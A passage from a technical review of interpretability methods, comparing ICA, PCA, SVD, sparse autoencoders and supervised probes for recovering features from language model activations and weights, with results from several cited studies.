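The labels show a bias towards simple patterns. Of the 150 components, 54 mainly responded to particular words, such as "after". Liu and Han measured how much of the preceding text each component needed to activate, and found that less Gaussian components needed less of it, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Some components responded to broader context. One in GPT-2 Small stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas autoencoder latents for the same sentence mostly peaked on one token or a short span.

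The comparison of ICA with other methods used the SAEBench probing tasks on two layers of each model. Each ICA and PCA component was split into a positive and a negative half, since the two signs can mean different things. ICA was consistently more accurate than PCA and competitive with public autoencoders that have much larger dictionaries. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat Matryoshka autoencoders restricted to the smaller parts of their dictionaries. Many linear directions can thus be useful for detecting known properties if they are not chosen by variance.

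Liu and Han also used targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether different concepts depend on different directions. For example, separate probes might recognise accountants, architects and dentists from short biographies. Researchers find the N directions that matter most to the dentist probe and set their values to zero. The score for dentists is the dentist probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss in the other probes, and the TPP score is the average over all the professions.

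ICA scored higher than the public autoencoders when N was small or moderate, but the autoencoders matched or passed it when N was large. A fixed N removes a much larger share of a small dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, an N of 500 removes about a third of ICA's maximum of 1,536 positive and negative halves, but only about 3% of a dictionary with 16,000 latents.

This second result is much weaker evidence than the probing result. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

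| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is almost as large as the score itself. With 500, the score fell as autoencoders trained longer, which, if TPP were accurate, would mean that training made them worse. Chanin concluded that researchers should not use TPP to evaluate autoencoders. Liu and Han cite this warning and treat TPP as only one piece of evidence. They also average over several layers and datasets, which reduces the noise but does not fix the score's decline with training.

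### Whether ICA and autoencoders find the same directions

If two very different methods found the same directions, that would be some evidence that the directions are properties of the model rather than of the method. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the public autoencoder direction with the highest absolute cosine. Across the 50 audited components, the median of these cosines was 0.44 for GPT-2 Small, 0.43 for Gemma 2 and 0.42 for Qwen 3.5. The highest were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.68, respectively.

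These cosines are far above the 0.15 or so we would expect by chance in 768 dimensions. But if both methods had accurately found the same feature, the cosine between their directions would be close to 1, and no pair in the sample came near that. For most components, either the methods found different features or at least one of the directions is inaccurate.

A component and an autoencoder latent can behave similarly even when the cosine between their directions is only moderate. The "after" component in GPT-2 Small had a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest latent, yet that latent was the most active one on the component's strongest example. For the component with the lowest cosine in each model, the nearest latent was inactive on the component's strongest example.

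### When researchers already have labels

Autoencoders do better than PCA on automated interpretability and sparse probing. But when researchers already know which concept they want to detect, the more natural choice is to train a probe directly on the activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The alternatives included logistic regression on the whole activation vector, regression on its leading principal components, and small neural networks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

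Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task on separate validation data, because picking the best method after seeing the test results would have favoured whichever approach had more versions. They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved performance. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes also did not help when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression with mislabelled training data, and did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

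One latent appeared to detect the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent had learned the English phrase, although its description was only about living rooms.

An earlier study at Anthropic found that autoencoder probes had a small advantage over ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage and traced it to a weak baseline. When the probes used only the last token, autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, with learned weights.

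Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AxBench* with many more concepts. For each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the autoencoders already had a matching labeled latent for every concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, written by language models. The difference in means (the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it) was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and the autoencoders were not competitive. Some of the autoencoders' failures may come from latents that represent a real feature but have the wrong label.

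The same benchmark tested steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to make a model write about a concept. A judge model rated how well each response included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, and the autoencoders again did poorly. *Steering LLMs?*, a 2026 reply, argues from tests on Gemma 2 9B that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, so the ranking for steering is less settled than the ranking for detection.

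### Why labels make the problem easier

Supervised linear methods can succeed for the same reason that SVD fails. Suppose we want the direction of feature 1 and have texts with and without it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the difference in means is

Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂ + … + Δₙwₙ,

where Δᵢ is the average value of feature i in the first group minus its average in the second. If the other features are equally common in both groups, all their terms disappear, and only a multiple of w₁ remains. This is true however many features there are and however much their directions overlap. In the pentagon, labels for one feature are enough to find its direction, although PCA cannot find any of the five.

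Researchers can compute a difference in means for every concept they have labels for, so the number of directions can exceed d. If the groups also differ in other features, the direction will partly reflect those features. For example, texts about living rooms probably mention more furniture than other texts do, so their difference in means would include some of the furniture direction.

A probe can find a direction that removes interference from other features rather than the direction the model uses to store the feature. In the model of width two, the difference in means for cats points along the feature direction, (1, 0). A linear regression would return (1, −0.75), the reading vector that removes interference from happiness. Both methods need labels for cats. SVD uses only the activations, so the success of supervised probes is not evidence that SVD can find unknown features.

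The results count against the strong claim that a dictionary has one accurate latent for every concept of interest. If it did, a probe using a few latents should detect those concepts about as well as a probe on the whole activation, but on most of these tasks it did worse. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage, and many of the tasks may not correspond to a single feature. They also note that autoencoders can split a concept into several parts, while an ordinary probe returns only one direction.

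### Good scores with most features missing

A method can do well on all these tests and still miss most of a model's features. Automated interpretability scores a sample of the directions a method found, so the features it missed don't affect the score. If a model had 10,000 features, a dictionary with perfect latents for only 100 of them could get an excellent score.

Probing tests for missing features only among concepts that someone has already labelled. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled concepts in their benchmark are a small subset of those a language model represents, and that the tests cover only a fraction of each autoencoder's latents. Even a perfect result on 35 or 113 tasks would be little evidence about rare features, which we expect variance-based methods to miss most often.

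The ICA audit shows why an interpretability rate is not enough to determine how many features a model has. If 142 of every 150 components have a usable label across the full set of 768, ICA has found about 727 describable directions in GPT-2 Small. But ICA can return at most 768 components, the model's width, so the count could not exceed 768 whether the model had 700 features or 700,000. Counting each component's positive and negative halves separately would at most double the count.

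A high score on these tests may not show that a method learned its directions from the data. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several of them.

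## What principal components and singular vectors do find

SVD is better at finding subspaces than at finding the features inside them. Suppose the pentagon of features lies in one plane of a 768-dimensional space, and the activations hardly vary outside that plane. PCA then finds the plane, though its two axes within the plane are arbitrary. Researchers also apply SVD to a model's weights, where it can sometimes find a feature that PCA cannot find in the activations.

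### The input and output directions of a weight matrix

SVD of activations depends on the text that produced them. A weight matrix M is fixed once training ends, so its SVD needs no text at all. It writes the matrix as a sum,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition takes the dot product of the activation vector with an input direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and scales an output direction uᵢ by the result. The terms are ordered by gain, σᵢ, rather than by the variance of the activations. The matrix amplifies v₁ more than any other direction, whether or not activations ever point that way.

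To read a residual-stream direction as text, researchers take its dot product with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary and list the highest-scoring tokens. Beren Millidge and Sid Black did this for GPT-2 models in 2022. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) credits them with showing that the tokens in a list often share a theme and that researchers can edit the directions. One direction in an attention head of GPT-2 Medium had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. With GPT-3 as the judge, about 70–80% of the top 30 directions in the feed-forward matrices had a recognisable theme.

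The themes became less clear further down the list, and by about the hundredth direction most had disappeared. Deleting the term for the fire direction made the model less likely to write "fire" when the prompt called for it, but deleting a single term rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

These results show that many of the leading singular vectors are meaningful, but they provide little evidence about whether singular vectors capture all of the model's features. GPT-2 Medium has a width of 1,024 and 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward block, so the matrix that feeds the neurons has at most 1,024 input singular vectors. Each row of this matrix contains one neuron's input weights, and the input singular vectors are the uncentred principal components of those rows. Rotating the rows into mixtures of one another would change what every neuron computes but leave the input singular vectors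 and singular values the same. The input singular vectors therefore cannot reflect how the nonlinear function treats each neuron.

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, turned the idea into a general method for feed-forward blocks. They treat each input direction as a detector and its paired output direction as the effect it triggers, then measure how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. On the GPT-2 family, this identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a dictionary. The decomposition also reproduces the weight matrix exactly, because its terms add up to the original. But any complete set of orthogonal input directions would do the same, so neither speed nor exactness shows that each pair corresponds to one feature.

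Manvi and Tajreen tried to improve SVD's results by splitting each matrix into blocks of columns and decomposing each block separately. In Gemma 2 2B, the second feed-forward matrix has 9,216 columns, one per neuron, so blocks of 512 columns give 18 decompositions. They scored each direction by the share of the matrix's actual output that lay along it, minus the share for a random direction. At layer 12, the average score was 0.122 for the blocks and 0.015 for the whole matrix.

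Much of this gap probably comes from blocks repeating similar directions. The shares of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. With the default of two directions per block, the comparison uses 36 directions, so the whole matrix's average could not exceed 1/36, or 0.028. The blocks' average of 0.122 means that their shares add up to about 4.4, which is possible only if their directions overlap heavily. Manvi and Tajreen also found that taking more directions from each block mostly added redundancy.

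A weight matrix can have a larger number of meaningful parts than SVD returns. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits weights into simple parts without requiring them to be orthogonal. In a toy network with 100 input features and 50 neurons, it split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 parts, one for each feature. SVD of that matrix gives at most 50 parts with nonzero singular values.

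### Why an attention head can reveal a feature

An attention block contains several heads, each of which decides which earlier tokens to take information from. If r is the activation vector of the current token and s that of another token, the head computes a score

rᵀΩs = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …,

where Ω is a matrix learned in training. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each term is large only if r has a large component along uᵢ and s has a large component along vᵢ. A second matrix determines what information the head copies. In GPT-2 Small, Ω has rank 64, so a head can test for at most 64 such pairs of directions.

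In *Beyond Components*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi asked how many singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They gave every direction in the attention heads and feed-forward blocks a weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. For most of the matrices, they replaced the values along switched-off directions with values from an altered prompt instead of zeros, which kept the activations closer to normal.

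One task was to complete sentences about two people, such as "Alice gave a snack to", with the right name. About 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task about choosing pronouns, about 3% gave 0.75, compared with 0.77. Results were weaker on a task about predicting a larger number, where the exact-match score was 0.33. The selected directions preserved predictions much better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values, so a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance.

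Individual directions within a head also seemed to serve separate functions. In one head known to matter for the names task, names averaged 3.5 along the seventh direction, while action words such as "went" averaged −4.4. Another direction responded mainly to names, and the first mainly to the first token of the prompt.

This is evidence that some singular directions are useful units, but the method could only select from the directions SVD supplied. It could not rotate them to match any real features that lay between them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say they have no formal justification for assuming that each singular direction is a separate subroutine.

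Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, supplied part of that justification. Suppose a head should attend to another token exactly when the current token has one feature and the other token has a second. They proved that, under their assumptions, training gives Ω a single nonzero singular value. If W contains the feature directions, the singular vector for feature i is proportional to

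(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ.

In the pentagon, WWᵀ is 2.5 times the identity matrix, so the singular vector of the head's weights points exactly along the feature's direction. PCA fails on the same arrangement because the activations vary equally in every direction. Unlike the covariance, the head's weights contain information about which feature the head uses.

If the features are unevenly spread, the singular vector is a reading vector instead. In the model of width two, the formula gives (1, −0.75) for cats, the vector that read the cat value without interference from happiness. Its cosine with the cat direction is 0.8.

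Franco and colleagues also trained Elhage and colleagues' toy model together with an attention head. In one run with 100 features and a width of 50, they trained the head to attend to 20 pairs of features. All 40 features ended up aligned with singular vectors, and the more important pairs had larger singular values. Singular vectors must be orthogonal, so the features had to move to align with them. During training, these 40 features became nearly orthogonal to one another and to the other 60.

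A trained transformer has many heads, and each may work best when different features are orthogonal. A test of less tidy arrangements used frozen features whose spread was as uneven as that of autoencoder directions in GPT-2. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. When a head needed more features than it had dimensions, some features shared a singular vector, but most singular vectors still aligned with features.

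Franco and colleagues tested the theory indirectly in real models. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few terms in the sum should account for most of its preference for that token. In Pythia-160M heads involved in the names task, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full preference. That count can understate how many terms matter, because one large positive term can reach the total while many others cancel each other out.

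In a second, more convincing test, randomly rotating the singular vectors while leaving the singular values unchanged eliminated the concentration in a few terms. Some of the largest terms also had small singular values, so keeping only the directions with the largest singular values would have missed them.

The theory explains why SVD can find features that a head uses, even in superposition. It gives no reason to expect SVD of one head to find all the model's features, since a head doesn't use most of them. The limit of d directions applies to each matrix separately, so combining heads can give more than d. The 144 heads in GPT-2 Small together have 9,216 pairs of singular vectors, many more than its width of 768. But different heads can use nearly identical directions, and nobody has shown that the combined directions cover the model's features.

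### Properties that matter at every token

Superposition depends on features being rare, but some properties, such as approximate position in the sentence, matter at almost every token. Sparse autoencoders tend to develop some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers have debated whether these are artifacts of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the dense latents of an autoencoder trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace that these latents span from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. Removing an equally large set of ordinary latents had no such effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations.

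Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each pair represented the positive and negative values along one line, which a principal component describes with a single direction. Some pairs tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others lay almost entirely within the leading principal components. A linear method suits this structure better than a sparse dictionary, although PCA may not give each property its own component.

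SVD of weights helped to explain some dense latents. Sun and colleagues decomposed the matrix that turns the final activation vector into token scores. They looked at the directions with the ten smallest singular values, which have almost no direct effect on which token scores highest. Of the latents whose reading vectors had more than a fifth of their length in these directions, 75% were dense. These directions can still have a function, because some of the latents changed how confident the model's predictions were, mostly by affecting the rescaling step before the output.

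Another dense direction dominates the variance in many models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer of ten language models. The cause is a small number of extremely large activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position in each text reduced the component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share remained at 99.7%.

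PCA finds this direction in one step, but a TopK autoencoder can build it from many combinations of latents, and the combination varies between training runs. Delisle and Tan removed the component before training the autoencoder and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The error on the remaining variance fell by about a third in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 5% in each of the other models they tested.

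With 64 active latents, the original autoencoders reconstructed the remaining variance better than the first 64 principal components did, and better than a version of PCA that could choose 64 components for each input. They still left 12–33% of that variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan's results support using PCA for one dominant direction and a dictionary for the rest, though neither reconstruction score shows that the directions are features.

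Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, gave the autoencoder a larger dense part. They trained a linear map restricted to 24 dimensions alongside the latents to absorb structure that does not suit a sparse description. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this removed up to 84% of the dense latents and improved sparse probing. They then measured how much the model's loss rose when they removed different parts of the activations.

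| Part removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| The learned 24-dimensional component | 7.5 times |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times |
| The 787 latents most aligned with the learned component | 2.9 times |

Deng and colleagues describe the learned component and the top 24 principal components as geometrically almost identical. PCA therefore found most of the right subspace, but the small remaining difference had a large effect. This fits the earlier finding that a direction's variance does not reliably indicate how much it influences the output.

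The factor of 7.5 does not measure how much information the component holds. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 12.5. If the model's normal loss is above 1.7, which is likely for ordinary text, a loss 7.5 times as high is worse than uniform guessing. In that case, removing the component must have made the model assign high probability to wrong tokens, perhaps because later layers received activations unlike any in training.

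A separate test gives better evidence about what the learned component encodes. Removing it reduced accuracy in classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 latents related to the topics made almost no difference. Deng and colleagues conclude that sparse dictionaries spread this dense information redundantly over many latents. But the component uses only 24 of the model's 2,304 dimensions, about 1%, which leaves almost all the space available for superposed features.

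### The smaller space that attention writes to

SVD also measures how many dimensions a set of activations really uses. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, did this with the effective rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then calculate

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

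Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is nine times the other, the effective rank is 1.38, because the activations lie mostly along one direction. Wang and colleagues applied this measure to 10 million activation vectors from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They also replaced the activations with their leading singular components and counted how many were needed to recover 99% of the loss caused by setting the activations to zero.

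| Activations | Effective rank, as a share of the width | Components needed, as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 39.1% |
| Feed-forward output | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

The pattern held across several model families and datasets. Wang and colleagues traced much of it to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, because this matrix shrinks some directions far more than others.

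This geometry can produce dead latents in sparse autoencoders. Training usually starts from random dictionary directions, and much of a random direction's length lies in dimensions where attention outputs barely vary. The corresponding latent then has small values, so a TopK autoencoder may never select it. Among autoencoders trained on different parts of Llama 3.1 8B, those for activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

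Wang and colleagues used SVD to find the subspace with the most variation and projected the initial dictionary directions onto it. In an autoencoder with a million latents, this change and an optimiser suited to sparse updates together reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. SVD helped without identifying any features, because the method only required the subspace where the activations lay.

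Attention outputs can have a low effective rank and still contain many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, their effective rank is 39.1% of the width, or about 1,600 dimensions, and many more than 1,600 sparse features could overlap within that space. Wang and colleagues measured only the size of the space.

### Circles of days and months

Some properties may each need several dimensions, in which case no single principal component or latent can represent them. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for such features. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Latitude and longitude would be independent parts if knowing one didn't help predict the other.

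A circle is irreducible in this sense. The two coordinates of a random point on it are uncorrelated, but knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Rotating the circle about its center doesn't change it, so no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder directions that had high cosine similarity to one another. They reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, then plotted the results along their principal components. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured how strongly the whole group was active.

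PCA displayed the circles well, but the autoencoder had first separated the days and months from everything else. In the full set of activations, the variance along a direction for days would be mixed with variance from thousands of more common sources. Even after the separation, if the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, PCA can identify only the plane they lie in, as with the pentagon.

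Engels and colleagues also found tasks that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solve with these circles, such as working out which day of the week comes a given number of days after another. Their interventions gave evidence that the models compute with the circles. A plot alone would be weaker evidence, because a circle could be a by-product of the text that the models don't use.

### Could correlations produce the circles?

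A rival explanation is that each month is an ordinary one-dimensional feature and correlations between months produce the circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the toy model trained on word counts arranged the months in calendar order, even though each month was a separate feature in its training data.

Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and is positive but falls with distance. The principal components of the twelve feature values are then waves around the calendar. The first is constant, and the next two are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year. A model that stored the months along these three components would give every month the same value on the first and place the months at different points on a circle in the other two. This resembles the arrangement in GPT-2, where the circle also appears in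 the second and third components.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the important finding is the order of the days, and that a list of features and their correlations would leave out structure the model needs. The calculation above weakens this argument for calendar words, because correlations alone can produce the order. But correlations do not explain every ordered shape, since the toy network that compared the positions of cities learned a map although no cities were correlated in its data.

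The two explanations are compatible. Correlations in text could create the circle early in training, and the model could then learn to use it for arithmetic. Interventions on a trained model show how it uses the circle, but not how the circle arose. Training models on text with the correlations between neighbouring months removed would test the circle's origin more directly.

The amount of superposition depends on whether the months count as twelve separate features or one circular feature. Twelve features would be sharing roughly two dimensions, whereas a single circular feature is two-dimensional and occupies two dimensions, in which case the circle is no evidence of superposition.

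### A curve for counting characters

The same problem arises for quantities that take many values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives tokens of varying length. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents this count along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace, and that attention heads transform such curves as the model computes its prediction.

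If the count lies on a curve that bends through several dimensions, a neuron can detect counts close to 40. Its reading vector can point towards that stretch of the curve, so that the dot product is highest there and lower on both sides. If the count lay along a straight line, a neuron that applied a threshold to the dot product could detect counts above 40, but not counts close to 40.

Sparse autoencoders split the curve into a family of latents, each active over its own range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these to place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. A follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also found latents whose activity rises and then falls as position in the line increases. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting.

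PCA can find the few dimensions that contain the curve, but its components do not correspond to particular counts. Each dictionary latent corresponds to a range of counts, and none represents the count as a whole. A larger dictionary could divide the curve more finely and so have more latents, even though the model represents no additional quantity.

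## How much of a model's features sparse dictionaries recover

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. SVD returns at most 100 directions for this data, so it can find at most 3.1% of the features. A sparse autoencoder can have a latent for every feature, so how many it finds depends on training. We can measure how many it finds directly only when the features are known, as they are in artificial data and, to some extent, in models trained on board games, so the evidence for language models is indirect.

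### Recovery in artificial data

Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on their data. Each had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input, the same numbers they had used to generate the data. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

| Autoencoder | Recovered when features are equally frequent | Recovered when frequencies vary widely |
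|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

All four explained about 71% of the variance in the second dataset. In the first dataset, the three that recovered almost nothing still explained about 67% of the variance.

A dictionary of random directions could explain about 90% of the variance without containing any of the features, because the dictionary has 32 times as many directions as the space has dimensions. A vector in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.34 with the nearest of 3,200 random directions, so subtracting its component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time with the direction nearest to what is left, removes roughly 90%.

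Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions, but they doubt that the advantage carries over to language models. The limit can't be the whole explanation, since BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents across a batch and still recovered only three features.

In the second dataset, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If the 7–9% were the most frequent ones, they would account for 50–59% of all the times a feature is active, and TopK's 43% would account for more than 98%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the features and still recover at least half of those active on a typical input. Even 7–9% is 224 to 288 features, more than twice as many as SVD could return.

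### How the matching rule changes the figure

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure recovery differently on their benchmark of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They pair each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs to maximize total cosine similarity, and report the average over those pairs. They recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents because they expect any dictionary for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. With dictionaries of that size, three quarters of the benchmark's features are unpaired and don't count toward the average.

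Chanin included a reference dictionary made of 4,096 true feature directions. It scores 1.0 under this rule, although it contains only 25% of the features. Shi and colleagues report that trained dictionaries score between 0.56 and 0.79.

A cutoff can also distort the figure. If the closest latent to every feature had a cosine similarity of 0.79, the autoencoder would score zero under the rule used by Korznikov and colleagues. With a cutoff of 0.3, a random dictionary would be credited with recovering nearly all 3,200 features under the same rule.

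Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four autoencoders on the larger benchmark and averaged the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest latent. With 20 active latents, the average was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. TopK found better directions than the others on both benchmarks, but the other three failed less completely here than on the benchmark with equally frequent features.

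A latent with the right direction can still activate at the wrong times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested each latent as a detector of the feature nearest to its direction. The best autoencoder, a Matryoshka design, had an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised linear probes. When more latents were allowed to be active, they detected more of a feature's occurrences but also produced more false alarms.

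The benchmark includes families of related features. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The benchmark defines every feature as a direction, so the autoencoders' errors can't be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The narrow dictionary causes some of the errors, because minimising squared error encourages a latent to mix several features when there are too few latents for each feature to have its own. But on Korznikov and colleagues' data, there were enough latents for every feature, and three of the four designs still missed most features.

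More thorough encoders don't necessarily recover features better. A Matching Pursuit autoencoder selects latents one at a time, as in the calculation with random directions above. It explained the most variance on the benchmark but found worse directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, it explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

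### Chess models

Researchers can list in advance the features that a transformer trained on a board game is likely to learn. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer of width 512 that had learned chess only from lists of moves. The model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

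They listed 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each property, they found the latent that detected it best and recorded its F1 score. Coverage is the average of these scores. They also tried to reconstruct the whole board by combining latents. For each property, they selected every latent that was right at least 95% of the time on one set of games. On new games, they predicted the piece whenever any of those latents was active.

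| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A coverage of 0.48 doesn't mean that the autoencoder found 48% of the properties, because a latent that has no false positives but detects only 32% of a property's occurrences also has an F1 score of 0.48. The higher reconstruction score suggests that many latents were like this and detected a piece only when it was part of some common arrangement. The dictionary contained much of the information about the board, but often had no single latent for a given fact.

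The large gap between the trained and random networks is good evidence that the autoencoder found something the model had learned. On language models, however, descriptions of latents scored almost as well when the network had random weights as when it was trained.

Easy guesses can still contribute to the reconstruction score. Shi and colleagues point out that in the same study, an autoencoder at layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, scored 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares.

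The probes recovered 768 properties from 512 dimensions. A direct count of more features than dimensions would confirm superposition. This result comes close, but the properties aren't independent. For example, a square holds at most one piece, and each side has one king. The result does show that the autoencoders missed information that a linear readout could recover.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that dictionaries with 8,192 latents had better coverage than those with 4,096, although the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity showed no difference.

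### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model, but researchers can check whether a dictionary has latents for particular concepts. Anthropic did this in its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet for groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that a concept's frequency predicted whether a dictionary would learn it.

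Sparse dictionaries may favor frequent features because of their training objective. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, with value t, giving it a latent reduces the squared error by about pt² per token on average. If features have similar strength, a dictionary with room for only m of them therefore reduces this error most by representing the m most frequent.

If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, the r-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/r. The rarest feature in a dictionary of the m most common features then has a frequency proportional to 1/m, so finding a feature ten times rarer takes a dictionary ten times larger.

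The amount of training data also limits how many features a dictionary can recover. OpenAI trained its 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared only about 40 times. The Zipf calculation also overstates recovery because it treats every additional latent as a new feature. Engels and colleagues cite work showing that larger dictionaries also learn narrower versions of features that smaller ones already had.

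### Dark matter

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is known as dark matter. Shi and colleagues report that each of the three dictionaries in the Claude 3 Sonnet study explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35%. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they give a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained share for a dictionary of m latents:

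0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317).

This gives an unexplained share of about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. It also implies that a dictionary of this kind would leave at least 18.6% unexplained at any size, although that figure is extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested.

To find out what this remainder consists of, Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict the error vector from the original activation. About half of it was predictable, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Features missing from the dictionary could produce such errors, because whenever one is active, its direction appears in the error and a linear readout of the activation can partly recover its value.

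When dictionaries grew but kept the same number of active latents, the predictable part shrank while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. If larger dictionaries are learning features that smaller ones missed, those features must have been mainly in the predictable part.

Engels and colleagues tested this by training new autoencoders on each part separately. The autoencoder for the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well, and its latents were harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise. Larger dictionaries did worst on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so making them bigger may not fix the hardest cases.

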